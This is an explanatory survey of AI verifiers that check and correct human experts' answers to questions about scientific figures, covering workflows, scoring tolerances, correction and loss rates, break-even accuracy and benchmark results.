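# AI verification and correction of expert answers to figure questions

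## Figure questions, verifiers and what counts as an improvement

In AI verification of expert answers, a human expert answers a question and an AI model, the *verifier*, judges the answer. If the verifier finds the answer wrong, either it rewrites the answer or the expert gets the chance to revise it. The whole procedure, from first answer to final answer, is a *verify-and-correct workflow*. The questions here are *figure questions*, whose answers a reader has to read or infer from a scientific chart, diagram, micrograph (a picture from a microscope) or figure with several panels. The verifier receives the question, the figure and the proposed answer, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. A verdict of "incorrect" is a *flag*. Verification is appealing because experts misread figures, but verifiers misread them too, and a mistaken flag can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

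In an invented example, a paper on a new drug has a figure with two panels of bars showing the level of a certain protein, panel A in liver cells and panel B in kidney cells. Each panel has a pair of bars at 6 hours and another at 24 hours, grey for untreated cells and blue for treated ones. The question is how the drug changes the protein level in kidney cells after 24 hours. In panel B, the 24-hour bars are at 40 units (grey) and 30 units (blue), so the drug lowers the level by a quarter. A biologist in a hurry reads panel A instead, where the 24-hour bars are at 40 and 60, and answers that the drug raises the level by half. The verifier flags this answer and explains that the values 40 and 60 are for liver cells.

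The next step depends on the workflow. In *model rewriting*, the model writes the final answer and the biologist does not act again. The answer on file now says that the level falls by about a quarter, from 40 to 30 units. *Advancing AI Research Assistants with Expert-Involved Learning* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) mostly used this method to correct biologists' answers about figures. Some systems add a loop, in which the model checks its own rewrite and tries again until it finds no more errors. An answer that passes this loop may still be wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) points out that the rewrite may have fixed the error, or only made the claim vague enough to pass, or the verifier may have missed an error that is still there. Systems also differ in how much the model may change. A full rewrite can spoil correct parts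 of an answer, so the system in *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), which repairs answers to financial questions, edits a draft only when it expects the edit to help, and then only through an addition or a local replacement.

In *expert revision*, the biologist sees the model's output and decides on the final answer. The output may be a flag alone, a flag with a reason, or a complete alternative answer. The biologist may reread panel B, copy the model's answer without checking the figure, or decide that the model is wrong and keep the original answer. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to repair faulty questions in a hard AI test named Humanity's Last Exam, models may likewise propose repairs, and experts settle the final version. *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts rate teaching videos with AI help, measures how experts judge the AI's output separately from how they act on it, since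 an expert can recognise a bad output without changing the rating already given.

### What figure questions ask for

Answering even the invented question means finding the kidney panel, finding the 24-hour pair, matching the colours to the legend, reading two heights and comparing them. *Curriculum-Based Measurement progress data* describes a three-level scheme that is common in research on graph reading. "Reading the data" means extracting a value, such as the height of the blue bar. "Reading between the data" means relating values, for instance to see whether the drug acts differently in liver and kidney. "Reading beyond the data" means making an inference or prediction, for instance about how the drug works, based on that difference.

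Real figure questions spread across all three levels. Liu and colleagues wrote 88 open-ended questions about ten figures, mostly from genomics and related fields. Some ask for a colour, a count or a ranking, while others ask for a summary of the figure, an account of a computational model's design, a recommendation or a biological insight. In *Decoding Scientific Experimental Images*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a standard set of test questions for AI models) from biomedical figures with an average of 14.3 panels each. Its tasks within a panel include estimating a value on a curve, describing the shape of cells and identifying the experimental condition shown. Tasks across panels include following a trend through a row of stained-cell images as the dose rises, and combining such images with a Western blot, a laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands. The highest-level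 tasks concern biological meaning and the size and statistical significance of a difference.

Even a single chart can be hard to read. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, lists operations that recur in professional chart reading: estimating a value against an axis with few labels, interpolating between contour lines, following one thin trace through many overlapping ones, and matching legend entries to the right marks. *CharXiv* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that uses charts from scientific preprints, notes that a reader faced with several subplots must first find the relevant one. It also includes questions that the chart cannot answer, for which the right response is to say so.

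### Why experts get them wrong

The biologist in the example correctly read the values 40 and 60 from panel A, but panel A shows liver data, and the question was about kidney cells. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) grades AI models with a scheme that separates this kind of mistake from a misreading, and the scheme also fits human answers. It checks four things: the object (kidney cells), the condition (24 hours, treated against untreated), the binding (the link between the object and where its evidence appears), and the query (the local reading or calculation). The biologist's answer fails only on the binding. Someone who found panel B but misread the blue bar as 35 would pass the first three checks and fail on the query. The two mistakes need different feedback. "Check the height of the bar" would help the person who misread panel B, but would send the biologist back to the liver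 data.

Missed groupings are easier to overlook because the reader is looking at the right part of the figure. Liu and colleagues describe a question about how a score relates to the abundance of different cell types in two regions. The correct answer treats each cell type separately, which the people who got it wrong mainly failed to do. The same kind of mistake in the invented figure would be to average the 6-hour and 24-hour bars and report one effect for the drug.

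Experts can also lack the knowledge a figure requires, because a doctorate in biology does not cover every kind of figure that biologists publish. Liu and colleagues describe a participant who could not interpret a complex figure that required knowledge of genome annotation, the labelling of stretches of DNA by what they do. Roth and Bowen, in *Professionals Read Graphs* (2001), argue from case studies of working scientists that graph reading depends on how familiar the scientist is with the phenomenon on the graph, and is not a general skill. If they are right, an immunologist who answers questions about spatial genomics may be closer to a well-educated outsider than to an expert.

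Tsai, Hahn and Siegler (2026), in *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension*, offer a reason why careful people make such slips. In their account, a reader has to combine a graph's visual pattern (slopes, heights, shapes) with its labels, scales and units, and then pick out what the task requires. People take in the pattern far more reliably than the labels, so they can easily confuse two panels with the same layout and colours but different words at the top.

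Sometimes the figure is at fault. *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications* documents how often published biology images lack complete scale information or clearly labelled insets. *Identifying images in the biology literature that are problematic* describes colour contrasts that may be indistinguishable to readers with a colour-vision deficiency, which affects up to 8% of men. Looking again does little for a reader who cannot distinguish the colours, but a verifier that reads the image's colour values might help. If the scale bar is missing, neither the expert nor the verifier can read the scale from the figure.

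### Scoring an open-ended answer

Showing that a workflow improved an answer requires scoring the answer before and after. This is trivial with multiple choice, which Roberts, Han and colleagues (2024) chose for *SciFIBench* partly because free-form interpretation of figures has no obvious objective measure. But experts at work do not pick from a list, and benchmarks have also been moving towards open responses. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) replaced the multiple-choice figure questions of an earlier biology benchmark with open-response ones, and told their question writers that the answer should come only from the figure, not from the rest of the paper.

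Whether a numerical answer counts as correct depends on the tolerance. Suppose the biologist reads the blue bar in panel B as 31 and the reference answer is 30, an error of 3.3%. *ChartAgent* (2025) follows the usual convention in chart research and accepts anything within 5%, so 31 is right. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) sets the limit at 2%, because people's own estimates stay within that margin, so 31 is wrong. If the verifier then changes 31 to 30, the change counts as a correction only under the 2% limit. *ParseBench-2* (2026) varies the tolerance according to whether the chart prints its values, since a reader can copy a printed label but must estimate a height from an axis. Garre and colleagues reject any blanket percentage and have experts set a range for each question. For a reading of 150 miles per hour on a wind-speed map, the range may be 140 to 150, while a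 child growth chart with fine gridlines may support a reading to within half a centimetre. This approach seems the soundest, though it takes an expert's time for every question.

Answers in prose are harder to score than numbers, because two competent biologists could write quite different, defensible paragraphs on what the liver and kidney panels suggest about the drug. Garre and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding open-ended questions, and they give credit for a multi-part answer only if every part is correct. Liu and colleagues keep open-ended questions and give partial credit. They split an answer into blocks of sentences and score it by the share of blocks that are correct, so length affects the score. An answer that consists of one wrong sentence scores zero, but the same sentence after three true remarks about the figure scores 75%. A wordier rewrite can therefore gain points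 without correcting the error. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared three-way marks with pass or fail and found that partial credit also makes graders less consistent.

Graders need a written standard. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI graders without a rubric, a list of what earns points, give inflated scores that diverge from one grader to another. The standard can also be faulty. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checking, describes checkers that reject right answers over wording or notation, and reference answers that are wrong. A right answer can also rest on a misread figure. If the question had only been whether the drug lowers the protein in kidney cells, "yes, from 60 to 40" would be right about the yes but wrong about both values. Lu and colleagues built their benchmark to expose such answers, which scoring only the final answer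 would miss.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Once there is a rule for right and wrong, every answer that goes through the workflow ends in one of four ways.

| First answer | Final answer | How it could come about in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The biologist reads panel B, and the verifier raises no flag |
| Right | Wrong | The biologist reads panel B, the verifier mixes up the panels, and "falls" becomes "rises" |
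| Wrong | Right | The biologist reads panel A, and the flag leads to a correct answer from panel B |
| Wrong | Wrong | The verifier misses the error, or the new answer uses the 6-hour bars |

Because answers can get partial credit, the table needs a cut-off. Liu and colleagues set it at 0.5, so an answer counts as right when about half of its blocks are right.

Two rates summarise the table. The *correction rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right, and the *loss rate* is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong:

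correction rate = (wrong to right) ÷ (wrong to right + wrong to wrong)

loss rate = (right to wrong) ÷ (right to wrong + right to right)

Suppose experts answer 100 questions and get 70 right and 30 wrong. After the workflow, 12 of the 30 wrong answers have become right and 7 of the 70 right answers have become wrong. The correction rate is 12/30, or 40%, and the loss rate is 7/70, or 10%. The difference between the two rates isn't meaningful because they are shares of different groups. Some papers call the loss rate the "misleading rate". *When Self-Verification Hurts* uses "recovery rate" and "damage rate" for similar measures, which it estimates separately for each kind of edit.

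Both rates require scoring every answer before and after the workflow, including those that were initially right. A study that follows only the wrong answers can measure a correction rate but cannot detect losses. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* describes a case where a verifier rejects a correct claim and the rewrite introduces an error, which cannot be detected by scoring only the initial answers.

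### Three things "improvement" can mean

The claim that feedback improves human accuracy is ambiguous, and the ambiguity has practical consequences.

Improvement can mean that the final answer on file is better, whoever wrote it. This may be all that counts for someone who maintains a database of experimental findings. To show this kind of improvement, a study compares first and final answers to the same questions against the same reference answers, which is possible in either form of the workflow. In model rewriting, however, a better final answer is weak evidence of human accuracy, because the model writes the final version. To find out whether the biologist's draft contributed anything, a study also needs a *model-alone arm*, in which the model answers the question without seeing the draft.

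Improvement can also mean that experts are right more often after they revise. Measuring this requires experts to make the final decision, so answers rewritten by a model cannot serve as evidence. It also requires a control group of experts who review their answers without feedback, an *unaided second look*, because the biologist who read panel A in a hurry might have noticed the word "liver" on any second reading. A gain over that group shows that experts' final answers are right more often, but the experts may not have read the figure any better, since a biologist who copies the verifier's sentence without opening panel B also counts as right.

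The most ambitious meaning of improvement is that the expert later does better without help. Testing this claim about learning requires new figures, no verifier during the test, and a comparison group that had the same practice without the verifier's feedback. The figures must be new because experts might remember the answers to old questions. Improvements in the recorded answers need not carry over to unaided work. A biologist who learns from the verifier's flag to check panel titles should do better on the next figure, but one who relies on the verifier to catch such mistakes may check titles less and could do worse without it.

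## The arithmetic of when checking raises accuracy

A workflow that corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones sounds like a good bargain, but whether it raises accuracy depends on how often the expert was right to begin with. Let A be the expert's initial accuracy, c the correction rate and l the loss rate. The initially right answers are a share A of the total, and a fraction 1 − l of them stay right. The initially wrong answers are a share 1 − A, and a fraction c of them become right. Adding the two gives

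final accuracy = A(1 − l) + (1 − A)c

In the earlier example, an expert got 70 of 100 questions right, so the final accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, a gain of five percentage points. With the same two rates, an expert who starts at 90% ends at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, a loss of five points.

### The break-even point

Subtracting A from the final accuracy leaves the change that the workflow makes:

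change = (1 − A)c − Al

The change is positive when (1 − A)c is larger than Al, which is the same as c being larger than A(c + l). Checking therefore helps only if

A < c/(c + l)

With a correction rate of 40% and a loss rate of 10%, the break-even accuracy is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. The formula holds exactly for any set of questions scored before and after checking. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) used a similar split, between keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones, for language models that revise their own work. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how steeply the required correction rate rises with the expert's initial accuracy, A. To break even, the correction rate must be A/(1 − A) times the loss rate, which is 3 times at an accuracy of 75% and 19 times at 95%. Since a correction rate cannot exceed 100%, no workflow can help an expert at 95% if it changes more than one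 in 19 right answers to wrong ones.

The effect appears in data on language models, to which the same arithmetic applies. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models reconsider their own answers. Two of them, on different tests, each corrected 35% of their errors. Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. It changed only 5.4% of those right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on school mathematics problems and gained 25.5 points, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones.

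Accuracy before and after checking is not enough to work out how often the checker corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich uses a published test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. The model may have corrected nothing and spoiled eight answers, or corrected all nine of its errors and spoiled 17. At the same rates, someone who starts at 60% would fall to about 57% in the first case and rise to about 95% in the second.

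### What goes into the two rates

To correct a wrong answer, the verifier has to flag it, and then the new answer has to be right. The share of wrong answers that the verifier flags is its *detection rate*. The share of right answers that it flags is its *false alarm rate*. Under model rewriting,

c = detection rate × chance that the rewrite of a flagged wrong answer is right

l = false alarm rate × chance that the rewrite of a flagged right answer is wrong

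A study that records only verdicts measures the first factor in each line, so Reitich separates such studies from studies of corrected answers.

How much the second factor matters depends on the question. If the only possible answers are that a drug raises or lowers a protein, a correct flag on "raises" means the answer is "lowers". A model that always switches after a flag then has a correction rate equal to its detection rate and a loss rate equal to its false alarm rate. With more possible answers, a correct flag rules out one answer but doesn't identify the right one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) isolated the step of finding the right answer by telling models which of their answers to four-option questions were wrong, without revealing the right option. Guessing among the other three options would be right a third of the time. The models differed in how many flagged errors they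 repaired. Compared with reflection without the hint, accuracy rose by 7.4 points for GPT-4o and by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. A question about the height of a bar has no list of options, so guessing would help even less.

A false alarm does not always make a correct answer wrong either. The verifier may flag a loose phrase, and the rewrite may fix the wording without changing the correct value.

### A worked example

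All the numbers here are illustrative. A verifier flags 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, and the model rewrites every flagged answer. It corrects 75% of the flagged wrong answers, but it also makes 40% of the flagged right ones wrong.

c = 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525

l = 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06

break-even = 0.525/(0.525 + 0.06) ≈ 0.90

An expert with 80% accuracy answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. The verifier flags 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones. On average, rewriting the flagged answers corrects 10.5 wrong answers and spoils 4.8 right ones, which raises accuracy to 85.7%. An expert with 95% accuracy gets only five wrong. The same workflow corrects 2.6 of them on average and spoils 5.7 of the 95 right answers, so accuracy falls to about 91.9%. Even if the workflow corrected all five errors, accuracy would still fall to 94.3%, because it spoils 6% of the right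 answers and the limit is one in 19, or about 5.3%.

| Initial accuracy (illustrative) | Corrected, per 100 questions | Spoiled, per 100 questions | Final accuracy | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.0 | 3.6 | 77.4% | 24% |
| 80% | 10.5 | 4.8 | 85.7% | 46% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 5.4 | 89.9% | 66% |
| 95% | 2.6 | 5.7 | 91.9% | 80% |

Weaker experts gain more from the same verifier because they make more errors for it to correct and give fewer right answers for it to spoil. The workflow also narrows the accuracy gap between any two experts, multiplying it by 1 − c − l. That factor is 0.415 here, so the 15-point gap between the experts at 80% and 95% shrinks to about six points.

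The table holds the two rates fixed for everyone, which probably makes the verifier look more useful than it is when the expert is strong. The errors of someone who is right 95% of the time are probably on hard figures, which may be hard for the verifier too. *MMErroR* (2026), a test of whether models that read images can diagnose faulty reasoning, found that they did so more reliably on questions they could answer themselves. The rates also change with the mix of questions. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems of varying complexity and used them to predict accuracy at a single level of complexity. For one pairing of models, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points using one pair of rates for all problems, and by 3.8 using separate rates for each level. Rates estimated on bar charts may predict accuracy on multi-panel micrographs just as poorly.

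The last column of the table follows from a formula familiar from medical screening, which *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* applies to hospital alarms. In the terms used here,

share of flags that are correct = (1 − A) × detection rate ÷ [(1 − A) × detection rate + A × false alarm rate]

The share of flags that are correct falls as errors become rarer, even for an excellent verifier. If one answer in 100 is wrong, a verifier that flags 99% of wrong answers and only 1% of right ones will be mistaken in half of its flags. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes the same difficulty in detecting rare mix-ups of blood samples, where a slightly higher false alarm rate can create a lot of manual checking. When experts revise their own flagged answers, every false alarm likewise makes the expert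 read the figure again. But a verifier can raise accuracy even when most of its flags are false alarms. In the worked example, an expert's accuracy would rise from 85% to 87.8% although 55% of the flags would be mistaken, because a false alarm spoils an answer less often than a correct flag fixes one.

If the workflow were run again with the same rates, accuracy would move towards the break-even point from either side, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives for models revising their own answers. The expert at 80% would reach 88.1% after a second round, and the expert at 95% would fall to 90.6%. The rates would probably change, though, because the errors left after one round are those the verifier missed or failed to repair. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* ran up to five rounds and found that revisions after the first added almost no information.

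### When the expert can reject the correction

Under expert revision, a proposed correction changes the final answer only if the expert accepts it. Each rate gains a third factor:

c = detection rate × chance that the rewrite is right × chance that the expert accepts a right rewrite

l = false alarm rate × chance that the rewrite is wrong × chance that the expert accepts a wrong rewrite

This is a simplification, because an expert may also respond to a flag with an answer of their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula and separates two traits the formula combines: how readily people take advice in general, and how well they tell good advice from bad.

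An expert's readiness to accept rewrites does not by itself change the break-even point. If an expert accepts half of all rewrites at random, c and l are both halved, so c/(c + l) is still about 90%. The expert at 80% accuracy then gains 2.9 points instead of 5.7, and the expert at 95% loses 1.5 instead of 3.1. The break-even point rises if experts can tell good rewrites from bad ones. If they accept 80% of the right rewrites and 30% of the wrong ones (again illustrative), c is 0.42, l is 0.018 and the break-even point is about 96%. The expert at 80% then reaches 87.0%, and the expert at 95%, who lost accuracy under model rewriting, rises slightly to 95.4%.

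Caution also limits the gain in accuracy, because people who are wary of AI advice reject some of the correct advice too. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people accepted 34% of correct AI advice that contradicted them and 20% of incorrect advice. At those rates, the expert with 80% accuracy would reach only 82.6%.

### Errors that the expert and the verifier share

The detection rate, treated as given so far, depends partly on whether the verifier goes wrong on the same questions as the expert. Suppose a simple verifier answers each question itself and flags any expert answer that differs from its own, and that it and the expert each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on four questions (20% of 20%), only the expert is wrong on 16, and only the verifier is wrong on another 16.

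Under model rewriting, where the model's answer replaces the expert's whenever they differ, this verifier does not improve accuracy. Over 100 questions, the workflow gains 16 correct answers and loses 16, so accuracy stays at 80%. If the expert instead decides which replacements to accept, and accepts 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the workflow gains 11.2 correct answers and loses 4.8, raising accuracy to 86.4%. Because the expert and the model are equally accurate, the improvement comes entirely from their making errors on different questions and from the expert resolving disagreements correctly more often than not.

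If the expert and the verifier each make 20 errors and 12 of them fall on the same questions, the verifier could correct only the other eight expert errors, and the same expert reaches 83.2% accuracy. If all 20 fall on the same questions, the expert stays at 80%. The verifier raises no flag when both give the same wrong answer, and when their wrong answers differ, the expert can only choose between two wrong answers.

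Checking can raise accuracy even when the verifier is less accurate than the expert. If the expert answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the verifier answers 70 correctly, with independent errors, the verifier is right on 14 of the expert's 20 errors and wrong on 24 questions that the expert got right. An expert who accepts 70% of the correct changes and 30% of the wrong ones gains 9.8 answers and loses 7.2, which raises accuracy to 82.6%. But if the verifier also gets 15 of the expert's 20 errors wrong, with the same overall accuracy and acceptance rates, checking lowers the expert's accuracy to 79%.

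Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions for a person and an AI together to outperform either alone, based on whether the person, the AI and the final decision are each right or wrong. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees, the workflow beats the expert alone only when the expert adopts a right correction in more cases than they give up a right answer. It beats the model alone only when the expert overrules the model rightly in more cases than wrongly. In seven clinical case studies, they found that a large advantage for the AI could prevent a joint gain, because people then corrected its errors less.

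Agreement alone doesn't measure how much judges' errors overlap, because accurate judges agree often even if their errors are independent. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) instead uses *excess joint error*, which is how much more often both are wrong than independence would predict. In the example with 12 shared errors, it is 12% minus 4%, or eight percentage points. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. It is 0.5 in the same example.

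Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, gave 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 models. The highest agreement between a model and the human majority was a kappa of about 0.4. When people saw the question first and took as long as they liked, each model was right on 32 to 71 questions that the majority missed. In the illustration with two judges who are each 80% accurate, a kappa of 0.4 would put the final accuracy at 83.8%, compared with 86.4% if their errors were independent. The participants were not experts, and most of the images were not scientific figures. Many of the questions that only the models got right involved small details in large images, which people could not enlarge. An expert who can zoom in on a figure would leave fewer such errors for a verifier to catch.

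Results from medical diagnosis are more encouraging, though they come from written cases. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a given model left it out. Adding even the weakest of five models, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally improved the combined diagnosis slightly. Because the study combined diagnoses by weighted voting, it supports the claim that it is useful for physicians and models to make different errors, but it doesn't show that physicians would have recognised the right corrections.

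In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between human and model errors on one set of forecasts and 0.22 on another, about the results of social science experiments. They also tried prompts that asked the model to argue against the obvious view or look for what people miss, but only one combination of prompt and dataset made the correlation negative.

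Choosing a different model as the verifier may help more than rewording the prompt. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 language models as solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. They found that verification helped less when the solver and verifier were more alike. Models tended to accept wrong answers that resembled their own reasoning. The same could happen if an expert drafted an answer with a chatbot built on the same model as the verifier.

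## How well models judge answers about figures

A verifier that cannot read a figure is unlikely to catch someone else's misreading of it. In *CrossPanel*, a set of 2,650 multiple-choice questions about multi-panel figures, Lu and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 73.4% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 67.6%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 45.0% correctly. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. o1 would probably have scored higher than GPT-4o, so the gain since o1 is likely to be smaller than the 23 to 28 points between GPT-4o and the two newer models. But both newer models are small and cheap, and the strongest models of late 2026 were not tested.

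Every model did worse on questions where one reading determined where to look next, such as picking a treatment group by its six-month result and then reading another result for that group at twelve months. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 70.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 85.9% of those that combine separate readings.

Multiple choice also inflates scores. When Lu and colleagues made the answer options more descriptive, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B gained 8.1 points with the figure and 7.4 points without it, so most of the gain presumably came from clues in the options. Laurent and colleagues note that models had neared perfect scores, or passed human level, on parts of the original LAB-Bench, which was multiple choice. On LABBench2, which has open answers and more realistic tasks, models scored 26 to 46 points lower in comparable task families. In its figure questions,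 the model gets the figure alone, gets the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself, so a low score may have little to do with reading figures. In *BioMedArena* (2026), six Claude and Gemini models averaged about 26% on these questions, but their tools could handle only text.

Models can be compared with experts on a slightly different task, deciding whether a figure supports a claim. In *M2-Verify*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people with graduate degrees judge 200 claims without knowing the right verdicts. The pairs agreed on 79.6% of claims about general science and 65.4% of medical ones. Ansari and colleagues treat these agreement rates as a human baseline, but two people can agree and both be wrong. If each person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The agreement rates would then imply an accuracy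 of about 88% in general science and 78% in medicine. These estimates are rough, because people could also answer that they couldn't tell, and any shared errors would make the true accuracy lower. The best models in the study reached 70.4% in general science and 77.5% in medicine. These were small models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may match people in general science too.

### Checking claims against figures

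M2-Verify contains about 469,000 claims. To produce them, a model read a figure, its caption and the paragraph that discusses it, and extracted one of the paper's conclusions. A model then altered some of these claims to make them false. In medical claims, for instance, it could change a number, swap the diagnosis, move a finding to a neighbouring part of the body or reverse a comparison. The verifiers saw the figure, caption and claim, and answered yes or no.

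Ansari and colleagues report scores that combine true and false claims, so readers cannot work out the detection rate or the false alarm rate from them. They also break down the medical results by type of alteration. Since an altered claim is false, these scores should be detection rates. The rates vary, as seen in the results for two open-weight models.

| What the alteration changed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
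|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal status | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| A number | 79.0% | 37.7% |
| The diagnosis | 74.8% | 37.4% |
| The location in the body | 61.6% | 20.5% |
| The direction of a comparison | 48.2% | 21.4% |

InternVL3-8B caught far fewer errors of every type than the other model, but its overall accuracy on medical claims was higher, at 76.8% against 71.3%. A verifier that misses most errors can still have high overall accuracy, because accepting nearly every claim gets the true ones right. Both models mostly missed reversed comparisons, which is the mistake the biologist makes in the invented example.

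Even the scores in the better column may be a poor measure of how well models read figures. Without the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still judged 71.0% of the medical claims correctly, almost the same as with it. Ansari and colleagues had discarded medical claims that a model could verify from the caption alone, but some clues evidently remained in the captions or the wording of the claims. Images mattered more in general science, where the same model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 53.2% without them.

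The reference verdicts are not fully reliable either. When experts saw the verdict along with the claim, they agreed with it for 84.9% of medical claims and 79.2% of general ones, so some of the verifiers' apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the data. Small models can also improve with training. Training LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision on the benchmark's own examples raised its scores by as much as 28.9 points in one field, mathematics.

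### Checking answers about medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a verify-and-correct workflow, because its verifiers judged answers to questions. Six small open-weight models answered questions from five collections of medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session, with the image and the question but no reference answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, a detection rate of 29%.

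The false alarm rates follow from the study's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers accepted. Balanced accuracy ranges from 52% to 60%, where a coin toss would score 50%. Across the five collections, false alarm rates range from 12% to 20%, averaging 16%, and detection rates range from 24% to 32%, averaging 27%.

If rewriting corrected 75% of flagged wrong answers and spoiled 40% of flagged right ones, as in the earlier worked example, a verifier with a detection rate of 27% and a false alarm rate of 16% would help only experts whose accuracy is below 76%. An expert at 80% would drop to 78.9%, and about 70% of the flags on that expert's answers would be false alarms.

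Scientific charts may be easier to check than scans. In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, five models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about general images. The tested models were also much weaker than the best available in 2026. The rates are therefore a reason for caution when weak models check hard images, but a poor estimate for a leading model checking a bar chart.

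Jin and colleagues tried to repair the verifier with MirageCheck, a method that rechecks every answer the verifier has accepted. In the invented example, suppose the verifier has accepted the biologist's answer that the drug raises the protein in kidney cells. The model first answers the question without seeing the biologist's answer, and concludes that the protein falls. It then turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which of the two 24-hour bars in the kidney panel is higher. A fresh session gets only the figure and this question, and answers that the grey bar is higher. Finally, the model gets this observation and the two competing answers in random order, and picks the answer that fits the observation. If it picks "falls", the verifier withdraws its acceptance.

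MirageCheck more than doubled the average detection rate, from 27% to 60%, but the false alarm rate, again calculated from the balanced accuracy, rose from 16% to 38%. With the same assumed rewriting rates, the break-even accuracy falls only from 76% to 75%. An expert who starts at 80% would end up at 76.9%, lower than with the ordinary verifier, while one who starts at 50% would gain 15 points instead of seven. MirageCheck therefore suits settings where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, and Jin and colleagues consider medicine such a setting.

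Jin and colleagues also let the models revise their own answers over five rounds of feedback. With ordinary checking, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the collection, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, the better verifier, average accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost the same as before the revisions.

### Right answers that rest on wrong evidence

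Many verifiers explain their verdicts, because a verdict alone gives an expert little to work with. The explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Lu and colleagues had 15 models answer 251 of the *CrossPanel* questions with a short explanation. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, then compared each explanation with reference records that people had reviewed. The share of correct answers whose explanation contained an explicit factual error ranged from 8.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 56.6% for the small open model Molmo2-8B. It was 10.6% for GPT-5.4 mini and 24.8% for GPT-4o.

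In one case, Qwen3.5-4B chose the right option about T cells, a type of immune cell, but matched the treated samples to the markers for the controls and gave the wrong ratio between them. In another, InternVL3.5-38B named the right state of a protein but reported a change of about −10 percentage points where the figure shows −6.

Errors like these can undo the benefit of a correct flag. Suppose the verifier rightly flags the biologist's answer, but its explanation gives the blue kidney bar a value of 20 instead of 30. A biologist who checks the bar will find that the explanation is false and may dismiss the flag. One who doesn't check may copy the 20 into the revised answer, which would then have the right direction but the wrong value.

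A more deceptive error is an accurate reading of the wrong part of the figure. On one question about cell shape, Qwen3.5-35B chose the human group instead of the mouse group and then read the human group's plot correctly. An expert who looked up the value in that plot would find that it matched. Checking an explanation therefore means checking that it refers to the right panel, group and time, as well as that its numbers are correct.

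Good explanations do not guarantee good verdicts. Ansari and colleagues had 20 experts rate the faithfulness of 240 explanations from three models on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 3.54, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowest, at 3.38, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B was better than GPT-5-mini at judging the claims. The models were also given the correct verdict before they wrote their explanations, which would not happen when verifying answers in practice.

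Lu and colleagues tested two ways to help models read the right evidence on 57 questions. One was a verified hint that named the relevant object and experimental condition but not the value to be read. The other was a set of enlarged sections of the figure. Qwen3.5-35B made the required reading on 29 questions with the full figure and a generic reminder, 42 with the hint, and 30 with the enlarged sections. Smaller models did best with both kinds of help. Jin and colleagues likewise found no reliable benefit from showing verifiers only the relevant region of a medical image. Cropping made the verifiers reject more wrong answers, but it seemed to make them reject even more right ones.

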